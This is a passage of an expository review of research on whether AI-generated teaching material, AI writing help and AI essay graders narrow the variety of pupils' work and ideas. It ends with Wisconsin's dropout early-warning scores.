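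The models' maths problems overlapped in wording 73% to 136% more than the curriculum's, measured by Self-BLEU, and their embedding similarity was 41% to 112% higher. Their essay comments were also more alike, by 45% to 98% in wording and 27% to 50% in embeddings. Masking widened the embedding gap for comments, but for maths it cut GPT-5.2's excess wording overlap from 116% to 46%. Much of the curriculum's apparent variety in maths therefore came from its names and numbers.

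Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then sorted the material into types. Its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of maths problems. When it sorted comments by the kind of revision requested, its labels matched on 96% of a sample.

| Type of material | Human share | Model share |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems that ask for a computation | 49% | 81% |
| Essay comments that ask for a mechanical fix, such as a spelling | 48% | 73% |
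| Essay comments that ask for more detail | 18% | 28% |
| Essay comments that supply the correction | 25% | 56% |
| Essay comments that give an instruction | 47% | 73% |

*Shares found by Tan and colleagues when they asked models for material directly. A comment can count in more than one row.*

Two of the nine problem types, computations and routine constructions such as drawing a dot plot, made up about 96% of the models' maths problems. By the entropy measure, the models' output therefore had at most about 1.9 effective types.

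### Prompting and training for variety

A direct request probably exaggerates the gap, because the models wrote each problem as if it were the only one, while curriculum writers produce about 74 problems for each unit and can see which kinds they have already included. Tan and colleagues also tried two prompts that ask for 20 items at once. One asks the model to estimate how likely each item is, which encourages it to include unlikely ones. The other asks for items that reflect diverse teaching values.

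For the two strongest models, these prompts cut wording overlap by about a third and embedding similarity by 28%. Gemini's maths problems became as varied as the curriculum's by embedding similarity (0.342 against 0.347), and this held after masking. Across the models, however, computation problems fell only from 81% to 64% of the total, and types such as analysing someone's reasoning stayed about as rare. Much of the added variety came from new wording for the same kinds of task. For example, the vocabulary of problems that ask pupils to interpret something grew by 91%, but such problems remained under 5% of the total. The essay comments followed a similar pattern, with requests for mechanical fixes falling by only 9%.

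Nearly two-thirds of Gemini's problems were still computations, which matters more for a pupil than the usual diversity scores. A developer relying on those scores could conclude that the issue was solved.

Tan and colleagues also trained the two smallest models further, using half of the maths units and half of the writing assignments for training and the rest for testing. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce human examples, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from paired examples to prefer the human version to a model's. Both methods reduced average similarity, by between 11% and 21% depending on the method and the measure, but computation and construction still made up 96% of the maths problems. After preference training, only 76% of the problems from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, were solvable.

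Fine-tuning on the essay comments changed the mix more, but unhelpfully. The models overused questions, which appeared in 41.5% of their comments compared with 27% in the training data. They also relied on stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?" and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as teachers did. The models were small and had only several hundred maths problems to learn from, so a company with a large model and more teaching material might do better. But a plausible general cause of the failure is that the examples record what teachers said without the judgement that led them to say it.

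### The human material is narrow too

Almost half of the curriculum's own problems were computations, and almost half of the teachers' comments were requests for mechanical fixes. Some of this is good teaching, since pupils need practice to become fluent and essays contain spelling mistakes. But Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Tools Transform Low-Demand Math Tasks?*, cite earlier research showing that many curricula have too many tasks in which pupils only recall a fact or follow a procedure.

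The reference set also covers only part of the curriculum. Tan and colleagues left out every problem that depended on an image or a table, which probably removed many tasks about reading graphs or comparing representations. They used only the end-of-lesson practice from one curriculum, which they describe as high-quality, so the set has no classroom discussions or longer investigations. The gap might have been larger with a broader human set and smaller with ordinary worksheets.

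Tan and colleagues conclude that models amplify the routines that are already most common in human teaching, but the curriculum they used for comparison is not the models' training data. If 80% of the maths problems on the web are computations, a model that produces 81% computations is reproducing its sources accurately. If the web's share is closer to 49%, something in training or prompting is increasing it. Going from 49% to 81% multiplies the odds of a computation by about 4.4. If a later model trained only on the first one's output and multiplied the odds by the same factor, the share would reach 95%. Nobody has tested that second round with teaching material.

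Narrow human material also limits one remedy for model collapse, which is to keep pre-ChatGPT text as a stable source. This preserves the text's variety but also its habits, so a new model would start from a mix in which computation is already the most common task.

Limited evidence from physics fits the idea that models copy their sources. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) sorted the learning goals in AI-written physics plans by Bloom's taxonomy, a standard ranking of thinking skills. Most goals fell in the two lowest levels, remembering and understanding, and goals that asked pupils to analyse, evaluate or create were extremely rare. The paper attributes this to the textbooks and worksheets in the models' training data, but it did not examine that data.

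### Asking for a specific kind of task

Teachers can also ask AI tools for a specific kind of problem. Fox and colleagues gave 11 tools six undemanding maths tasks and a published guide to levels of difficulty, and asked them to rewrite the tasks so that using a procedure builds understanding. The tools produced tasks at that level 64% of the time on average, with individual tools ranging from 33% to 83%. Tools made for teachers did little better than general chatbots. The ranking of tools means little because, with only six tasks, a single success changes a tool's score by 17 percentage points.

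Some of the failures were cosmetic changes, like the gains from diversity prompts. One original task asked for the decimal and percent equivalents of 1/2 and 1/4. Magic School, a tool for teachers, changed the fractions, told pupils to use long division, and asked them to explain and draw. The expert judges called these additions "window dressing" because pupils still had to follow a prescribed procedure. Half of ChatGPT's versions failed in the opposite way, by being more demanding than the teacher had asked for. This may be impractical in a short lesson, but it does not narrow the work. So models can produce rarer kinds of task when explicitly asked, and the 81% figure applies to what they offer teachers who don't ask.

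A school could try to correct the mix by having software label each task and then balancing the types, but the labels are also unreliable. *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (2026), an earlier test by the same group, found that the 11 tools put tasks at the right level 63% of the time. They gave too much weight to surface wording, so a computation that included the word "explain" could pass for a demanding task.

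### Essays that a model has rewritten

A model's habits can reach pupils through help with their writing as well as through teaching material. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, began with 1,375 real student essays on car-free cities and the American Electoral College. No students took part in the experiment. The researchers sent each essay to GPT-5 mini once with each of three prompts. The first asked the model only to improve the essay, the second to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and improve coherence, and the third to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then scored every version from 1 to 5 for overall quality and on five features of structure.

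Quality rose sharply under all three prompts, and the variance in scores for cohesion, meaning how well an essay's parts connect, fell by 68% to 78%. With the simple request for improvement, the least cohesive third of essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12, so the gap between them shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05. A teacher might welcome this, since it mostly brought weak essays up to the level of strong ones. But the 34 essays that scored highest on originality of structure fell from 2.86 to 2.05 on average, although some of that drop would be expected because they were selected for their high scores on a noisy measure.

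The type of prompt made the biggest difference to depth of argument. Variance in depth fell by 47% after the simple request and by 52% after the free rewrite, but rose by 89% after the specific instructions. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation comes from how people use AI and is not built into it.

That conclusion goes further than the data support. The standard deviation of depth rose only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.37 on a five-point scale. Essays that GPT-5 mini wrote from scratch had a standard deviation of 0.35, so a wide spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean that students' ideas survived. Variance in scores also doesn't show whether the arguments differ, since two essays that both score 3 for depth can make the same case or opposite ones. On all five features together, the rewritten essays were on average more than twice as far from the students' originals as from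 the model's own essays, whichever prompt the researchers used.

Real students usually go back and forth with a chatbot and reject some of its suggestions. This could preserve more of their own structure or gradually wear it away, and experiments with human writers can test which happens.

### What AI graders reward

If AI graders reward writing that resembles a model's, marking would push pupils in the same direction as the teaching material. The clearest evidence from real coursework and exams is a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays by 125 British undergraduates. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), the models gave higher marks than human examiners did to longer essays with wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. The models agreed with one another much more closely than with the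 examiners. They also bunched their marks in the middle. On average, essays that examiners gave 75 out of 100 lost several points, and those given 50 gained several. A student who took a risk that a human would reward with a top mark would therefore get a lower mark from the models.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two open-weight models that marked essays down for informal or non-native phrasing alone. They did not penalise maths answers this way, because "u gotta take away 5" leads to the same answer as "subtract 5 from both sides". The pressure on pupils' style would then be strongest in essays, which have no single right answer.

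Automated graders can also overrate text that a model wrote. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, used ten models to generate 2,000 essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Professional raters, who did not know that AI had written the essays, gave GPT-4o's an average of 4.67 out of 6. The test's automated scorer, e-rater, gave them 5.32, and it scored the essays of all ten models higher than the raters did. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, explains that e-rater learned from human essays, where good grammar and organisation usually accompany good reasoning. Models write polished essays that are not always well reasoned. A pupil who polishes an essay with a chatbot could get an inflated score for the same reason.

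The direction of the bias depends on the scorer. Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, compared automated scores for about 15,400 human essays and 3,000 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scorers built on pretrained language models rated the GPT essays 10% to 15% higher on average, even though the researchers had fine-tuned them only on human essays. Older scorers, which counted features of the text or used earlier kinds of neural network, rated the human essays considerably higher. The GPT essays had no human marks, so the comparison cannot show which scorers were more accurate.

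Two tests found no sign that models prefer their own output when they don't know its source. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. For products, the models picked the AI version 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. A model favoured its own text over other models' text by 1.9 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The test would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference but could have missed a three-point one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) used lists of story requirements, which carry no writing style, instead of prose. Ten models showed no preference for their own lists when they did not know the source. They gave higher scores to lists labelled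 as their own and lower scores to lists labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

A preference shared by different graders causes more narrowing than each grader's preference for its own maker's style, because it pushes pupils in different schools in the same direction rather than in different ones. A school could not avoid this by switching graders. Żatuchin's data come from product blurbs and film summaries, so it is still unclear whether the shared preference is as strong for school essays.

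A similar bias appeared in a study of feedback on programming answers. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by OpenAI's o1 with those of nine teaching assistants on 90 answers. Human judges rated o1 higher on average, though one of the assistants often wrote the best comment. A model judge rated o1's comments higher than the human judges did. Researchers who use models to evaluate teaching material, as Tan and colleagues and Inoshita and colleagues did, risk the same bias.

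Human marking can reward model-like writing too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean literature students scored 24 AI essays an average of 18 points out of 100 higher than six student essays. The student essays had the highest or joint-highest scores for creativity, but the 16-part marking scheme gave many points for correctness. With so few essays, the 18-point gap is a rough estimate at best.

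Some human readers penalise AI writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied almost 7,500 applications to an American master's programme that banned AI writing. Among applicants with similar records and essays of similar quality, each AI-written essay was associated with a 2.6-percentage-point lower chance of admission. In a separate test, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed AI had written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. The officers identified AI-written essays better than chance but often guessed wrong, so students who disguise chatbot-written text might escape the penalty.

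### What teachers select and what pupils learn

All of these tests measure what models produce or prefer, but teachers decide what reaches a class. They can discard nine problems and keep the tenth, or rewrite it. However, they can select only from what the model generates. If one in a hundred of a model's problems asks pupils to analyse someone's reasoning, a teacher who generates 20 has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. A teacher who asks for that type by name would see many more. None of the studies recorded which problems teachers chose or how they worded their requests, and the number of teachers who use AI for materials is a separate question.

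Judgements of quality also do not show what helps pupils. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) analysed AI feedback on more than 20,000 essay drafts by learners of English. Teachers mostly approved of the comments, and students liked more of them than they disliked, but the comments teachers rated highly were not reliably the ones students liked. Neither measure shows whether the students later wrote better without help.

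The type of a problem is also a weak guide to the thinking it prompts. A class may get more practice in explaining from a sheet of computations, if the teacher keeps asking why each step is valid, than from Jana's problem, if students copy the answer from a chatbot.

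## Randomised experiments with learners and writers

A few experiments that randomly assign AI help involve a tutor in a real school. Many more involve adults who write stories, essays or lists of ideas for an hour or less, and almost all the evidence about variety comes from this second group of experiments.

### A tutor that learns from its pupils

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor that adapts to learning data, in a five-month Python programming course taken by pupils at ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All pupils had the same lectures, the same bank of practice problems and the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and held back answers until a pupil had made a real effort. Half of the pupils, chosen at random, worked through the problems in each of the ten modules in a fixed order from easy to hard.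 For the other half, an algorithm set the difficulty of each new problem.

The platform logged every code edit, submission and chat message. Pupils had to solve each problem before seeing the next, so a record of who succeeded would have been useless. A raw count of attempts would also have been misleading, because some pupils resubmit after every small fix. A language model therefore counted only the submissions in which a pupil changed the program's logic.

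The algorithm keeps many guesses about a pupil. Each guess gives values for the pupil's starting level in the module, the level the pupil could eventually reach, and the speed of learning. Together these values imply how many serious attempts the next problem should take. When the pupil finishes a problem, the guesses that predicted well gain weight. Suppose two guesses start out equally likely, one implying 2 attempts on average and the other 5, and the pupil needs 4. Chung and colleagues used the Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, which gives 4 attempts a probability of 9% if the average is 2 and 18% if it is 5. The weight on the second guess therefore rises from 50% to 66%. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, picks the one with the highest predicted mastery, and sets only its first problem. It repeats this after each solution.

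The starting guesses came from a model that Chung and colleagues had trained on records from a pilot course in 2024. The pilot group's records therefore influenced what the next group practised, so the first half of the feedback loop occurred in real schools.

The pupils sat a final written exam without devices. Among the 770 in the analysis, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 56th percentile. The margin of error runs from 0.02 to 0.28. Chung and colleagues equate the gain to as much as six to nine months of schooling, although Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". Both groups completed the same number of problems, but pupils with the algorithm practised for about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the others. Beginners made almost all of the gain, scoring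 0.215 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.008 for pupils who already knew some Python.

This algorithm could do little to narrow what pupils learned. It chose the difficulty of problems but not the topics, and both groups had to solve at least two very hard, two hard and two medium problems in every module. It also optimised for predicted mastery, whereas the imaginary algebra tutor optimised for completion and so drifted towards whatever pupils finished. The Taipei result is good evidence that using learning data to guide teaching can help pupils when people have already decided what the course covers. It can't show what would happen if the same data were also used to choose the content.

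The exam score would not show narrowing, because a class in which every pupil solves a problem the same way can get the same average as a class that uses five methods. The other outcomes Chung and colleagues report are time, attempts, problems completed and the quality of chatbot conversations, none of which measures how much pupils differ. Researchers might detect narrowing from the exam scripts by counting the different approaches that pupils in each group took to the same question.

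### When the chatbot does the work

Every pupil in Taipei had the chatbot, so the trial does not show whether the chatbot helped. Hamsa Bastani, who also worked on the Taipei trial, had already led a trial in a Turkish high school that included pupils without AI (*PNAS*, 2025). Pupils who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than pupils who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints but withheld answers largely avoided this loss.

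The result fits the step in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model in which accurate advice replaces effort. It doesn't show how close a school might be to the collapse in that model, because the trial didn't vary the reward for studying. The trial measured a loss of skill, which could happen with or without a loss of variety, since pupils who have learned less may all make the same mistake or each make a different one.

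Guardrails alone do not always make a chatbot helpful. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an experiment at the University of Maryland, where Jing Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The assistant reduced students' engagement and grades. With only 30 professors, differences between teachers could explain part of the gap, but the negative result is a reason not to assume that the Taipei findings would carry over to a course without that study's algorithm, certificate or volunteers.

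These trials measured learning by grades, exam scores and engagement, so evidence on whether AI help makes people more alike has to come from the experiments on writing and ideas.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, distinguish novelty, a property of one piece of work, from diversity, a property of a set. Help can raise one and lower the other. If ten pupils each devise their own proof, several may be clumsy. If a chatbot gives all ten the same elegant proof, the average quality rises but the number of methods falls from ten to one.

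In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had some participants write eight-sentence stories alone, while others could see up to five story openings by a language model. Readers rated the stories by people with access to AI openings as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains for less creative writers, but those stories were also more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had earlier compared essays that people wrote with two versions of a model. Essays became more alike with the version trained on human feedback but not with the version before that training, which supports the suspicion that training on people's ratings amplifies what is already common.

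Youngblood and colleagues' review describes a study by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, who asked people to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. The ideas of people who worked alone were all different. Among ideas from people using ChatGPT, 94% shared concepts with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The same review cites an experiment in which each person's ideas were as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, and only the group's ideas as a whole became less varied. A pupil looking at their own work, or a teacher looking at one pupil's, would therefore not notice the narrowing.

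The average effect across many studies is smaller than the toy example suggests. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically reliable increase in similarity. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a shorter report on the same results, puts the increase at 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI-assisted similarity score would exceed a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The effect was stronger when the task limited what counted as an answer, as most school assignments do.

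*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) argues that most participants in these experiments have little reason to be different and little chance to go back and forth with the model. Both features could make the effect look larger than it is in practice. A novelist who wants to stand out might push the model away from its first suggestion. Pupils have less reason to do so, because a mark for a correct proof does not depend on whether a classmate used the same one. The weak incentive to be different in the experiments may therefore be realistic for homework.

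The second feature is that everyone usually gets the same model with the same instructions. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) offers initial evidence that giving the AI several distinct personas preserves the variety of a group's ideas. That would fit the theory of Thejaswi and colleagues, in which much of the loss comes from sharing one assistant.

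### Essays that change their minds

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied what people argue as well as how they phrase it. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and allowed the other 55 to use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. They classed 28 of these 55 as light users, who had the model write less than 40% of their text or none of it, and the other 27 as heavy users.

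A language model then sorted the essays into those that argued yes, argued no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone. Light users' essays resembled those of the control group, both when mapped by meaning and in the writers' own ratings.

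Participants decided for themselves how heavily to use the model, so the 68.9% figure does not come from the randomised comparison. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. A fair comparison would be between the 45 people in the control group and all 55 who had access to the model. If light users took a neutral position as often as the control group did, the increase across everyone with access would be about 34%, which is still large but much harder to distinguish from chance in a sample this small. The map that shows heavy users' essays in a tight cluster is also weak evidence of lost variety, because it was made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together and does not preserve the size of clusters.

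In a second study, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection by using essays from before ChatGPT. In 2021, 86 university students had written about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared their revisions with the students'. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in one direction. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, which made the essays more formal and less personal. Even when asked only to correct grammar, a model sometimes altered the conclusion. One student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, and Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could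 introduce them efficiently.

If a model moved every essay the same distance in the same direction, the essays would be as far from one another as before, so a shared direction does not by itself show a loss of variety. The models' edits most clearly show a change in the common style. This change matters for the feedback loop because a later model trained on the revised essays would learn about opinions that the students had not quite held. However, the students had no chance to reject the edits, and a writer who cared about the word "perhaps" might have put it back.

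The amount of text a model writes seems to matter more than whether people use a model at all. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely controlled this amount. Its experiment places the person at different stages of an otherwise automatic writing process.

### After the AI is gone

If people's writing becomes as varied as before once they stop using the chatbot, the feedback loop can pass on the similarity only through text that a model helped to write. If the similarity persists, it also enters text that people write alone, and the fraction s in the earlier example about the length of explanations would be higher.

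Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of AI help persist over a few minutes. They asked 460 people for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe, a common creativity test. In three practice rounds, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, another saw seven strategies for finding ideas, based on a brainstorming checklist, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did a last round without help.

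In the last round, people who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ reliably from the control group in originality or in the variety of their own lists. People who had seen strategies had less original ideas and less varied lists than people who had never seen AI output, and ideas also remained more similar across the group. This result bears on the concern about teaching because a tutor is more likely to pass on a method than a finished answer, and a pupil can apply a method to every later problem.

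But Kumar and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the source of the strategies mattered, because no group received strategies from a teacher. A teacher's list might have made people just as similar. Teachers would differ from a chatbot mainly in reach, since a teacher's favourite method spreads to a few classes and a chatbot's could spread to millions of pupils. The experiment also took about 12 minutes, so participants had little time to absorb the strategies and adapt them.

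In a second experiment, 640 people looked for one word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". People who had received guidance from the model later solved 10.6 percentage points fewer puzzles alone than the control group. The guidance was a single message rather than a conversation, so it is a poor stand-in for the guarded tutor in Turkey, but the result shows that help can do harm even when it withholds the answer.

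Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed people for longer. Sixty-one students at a Chinese university did creative tasks every day for a week and again on day 30. On days two to six, 31 of them used ChatGPT with GPT-4 while the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on days one, seven and 30. The ChatGPT users produced more ideas that raters judged novel and useful while they had it, but this advantage had mostly gone on day seven. The table gives two measures of how similar the students' ideas were when they were asked for unusual uses for an object.

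| | Similarity, without ChatGPT | Similarity, with ChatGPT | Spread, without ChatGPT | Spread, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (everyone alone) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Days 2–6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Day 7 (everyone alone) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Day 30 (everyone alone) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

*Results from Liu and colleagues. Similarity compares embeddings, and higher means more alike. Spread is the area that a group's ideas cover on a two-dimensional map, and lower means more alike. The averages for days 2–6 are calculated from the daily figures.*

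By the similarity measure, the gap between the groups was 0.13 while one of them had ChatGPT, 0.03 the day after it lost access and 0.06 a month later, so roughly a quarter to a half of the gap remained. By the spread measure, the groups were equal on day seven, the day after access ended, but far apart on day 30. That pattern is hard to explain as a lasting habit, which should be strongest just after practice and then fade.

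The gap on day 30 may be due to chance. Similarity is measured for a group rather than a person, so each day gives only one value per group. The calculation compares thousands of pairs of ideas, but the same 61 people wrote all of them, so treating the pairs as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of any difference. The object also changed daily, which alone made the control group's similarity range from 0.30 to 0.48 across days two to six. If a few students in one group happened to think of the same use for a sponge, the object on day 30, the gap could appear without any lasting effect of ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to run a larger study, but it does not yet show how long similarity lasts.

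Youngblood and colleagues cite an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in which people worked with a classifier that made systematic mistakes, and went on making the same mistakes after the researchers took it away. De Rooij and Biskjaer also conclude that similarity may persist after people stop using AI. Together, the experiments make it likely that people keep a method or mistake they picked up from AI for at least a few minutes. The only evidence that this lasts for weeks comes from one small group of students, and there is no evidence that it lasts for school years.

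### From one person to the next

The loop also needs similarity to spread to people who see only what others have written. In most experiments on variety, each participant works alone with the AI and the researchers pool the results afterwards. Youngblood and colleagues argue that the pooled participants are not a population, because none of them learns from the others. When participants can see earlier participants' work, the results differ and are sometimes the opposite.

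Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, used the same unusual-uses task as Kumar and colleagues, with 844 volunteers from 48 countries. Each participant saw six ideas for using an object, ranked them, and wrote one of their own, which the next participants in the chain saw. Each chain ran for 20 people and then started again. In the control chains, all six ideas came from people. In the other chains, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so.

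Chains with many AI ideas produced more varied human ideas. A random pair of ideas from these chains was further apart in meaning than a random pair from the control chains about 65% of the time when participants knew which ideas were AI's, and 63% when they did not. Including only a few AI ideas made little or no difference. The AI ideas did not affect how creative the participants' own ideas were.

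The reason seems to lie in the control chains, which had no AI ideas. People there copied one another, and their ideas grew more alike. On a scale where 100 stands for unrelated ideas, the distance between ideas fell by 0.39 with each new participant, or about 7 points over a chain. In chains with many AI ideas, the distance held steady or rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas interrupted the group's tendency to settle on one theme. Since human groups also narrow on their own, a fair test of AI has to use such groups as its baseline rather than assume that people would think independently.

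Three features of the experiment affect how its result applies to the feedback loop. The AI ideas came from a fixed model, ChatGPT-3.5, that never learned from the participants, so they brought in new information from outside the loop. Every participant in an AI chain saw AI ideas directly, so the chains do not show whether AI's influence would have passed through people who had never seen any. Participants also encountered the AI's ideas passively, reading them among other people's instead of asking a chatbot for help.

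This last difference may explain most of the conflict with the earlier studies. Kumar and colleagues also showed people AI ideas that they had not asked for, and during practice those groups' ideas were as varied as the control group's. Many participants used few of the AI ideas, and they submitted about five ideas per round after being shown seven. In Liu and colleagues' study, students worked with ChatGPT on the same kind of task, and their ideas became more alike. People who read an AI's idea can still react against it, but people who ask an AI for an answer tend to end up with the one it gives. Pupils do both, since they ask chatbots for help with homework and also read classmates' work and web pages that chatbots helped to write.

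Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, had people and GPT-4o rewrite a short story about a man named John whose cat has taken his keys. Writers were placed on 25-position grids, and in each of 25 rounds they chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it. One grid had only people, one only GPT-4o, and one a mixture. The AI-only stories began as the most varied, then drifted towards the same themes, with words like "cosmic" and "celestial". People kept John, the cat and the keys in their stories. Stories in the mixed grid became steadily more varied and ended as the most varied, which the researchers attribute to a balance between GPT-4o adding new elements and people staying close to the original plot.

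The finding rests on one grid per condition. A grid of 25 positions over 25 rounds needs 625 turns, and the researchers report 625 people in the human-only condition, 625 model calls in the AI-only condition, and 625 total turns in the mixed condition. One unusual story could therefore account for the differences. The measure also counts shared words, so stories that all start from the same paragraph about John's keys would look more varied as soon as anyone changed the subject.

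### A discovery that crowds out the others

The best evidence that AI influence can outlast the AI comes from an experiment using a game whose single best strategy is hard to find. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes 15 populations that began with only people and 15 in which three AI players joined the founding generation. Every later generation was all human, and each person chose a player from the previous generation to learn from. Only one of the 600 people in the human populations found the best strategy alone. In 9 of the 15 populations with AI founders, people still used it in the last generation, four generations after the AI players. In the other six, it appeared and then died out.

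This is the clearest evidence that people can pass on what a machine taught them to others who never met the machine, and here it was good for them. The way it spread is less reassuring for variety. Learners preferred the player with the highest score. In the first generation that learned from others, 90% of learners picked a machine, and by the last generation every player's line of teachers began with a machine rather than a human. That is progress in a game with one best answer. In subjects with several good answers, the same preference would let one machine's approach replace the others, and learners would have no way to know what had been lost.

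A laboratory experiment by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, summarised by Youngblood and colleagues, comes closest to reproducing the full loop. People first made a series of judgements with a mild bias, choosing one of two answers 53% of the time. A neural network trained on those judgements chose that answer 65% of the time. New participants started with no bias, at 50%, and drifted to 61% over six rounds of working with the network. The bias did not grow in this way when people took the network's place.

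The chain stopped there, but its figures can be used to estimate a second round. The network multiplied the odds of the favoured answer by about 1.65 when it moved from 53% to 65%. If a new network trained on the second group and multiplied the odds by the same factor, it would give the favoured answer about 72% of the time. The factor might not stay the same, and people outside a laboratory have other evidence that can pull them back. The judgements also had only two possible answers, so the chain shows a shift in belief, not a narrowing range of ideas. However, it tests together steps that the other experiments test separately.

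## School systems that learn from their own pupils

Education departments and software companies already retrain some systems on the results of pupils whom earlier versions assessed. Wisconsin did this with its Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The state's Department of Public Instruction launched the system in 2012 and withdrew it in October 2023. The scores guided support such as counselling and tutoring rather than the curriculum, so the Wisconsin case is evidence about whether records change what schools do for pupils, but not about whether they narrow what is taught.

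### Wisconsin's early warning scores

The system combined more than 40 facts about each pupil and school, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, race, family income and the size of the year group. It produced a score from 0 to 100 with a margin of error, usually about three points either way. It labelled pupils high risk if their whole range lay below 78.5, low risk if it lay above, and moderate if it included 78.5. Each year about 11% of pupils received the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one. DPI advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it. Schools could also set their own cut-off, according to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*.

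*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils did, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. If you pick one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not, there is an 80% chance that the on-time graduate had the higher score.

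The scores were good at ranking pupils but too pessimistic. Roughly 80% of white pupils who scored about 35 graduated, as did roughly 80% of non-white pupils who scored about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach white pupils before non-white pupils who were just as likely to drop out. Help that worked would also make the scores look pessimistic, because pupils would graduate despite the warning. But the graduation rates were about 45 and 20 points above the scores, far more than any effect of the warnings that Perdomo and colleagues could find.

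The researchers estimated that effect by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off, who were almost identical but got different labels. Among 1,888 pupils close to the line, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). When they doubled the width of the band around the cut-off, the estimate fell to 2.4 points. The label may therefore have had no effect. The method also cannot show how much schools helped pupils far below the line, who may have received the most support.

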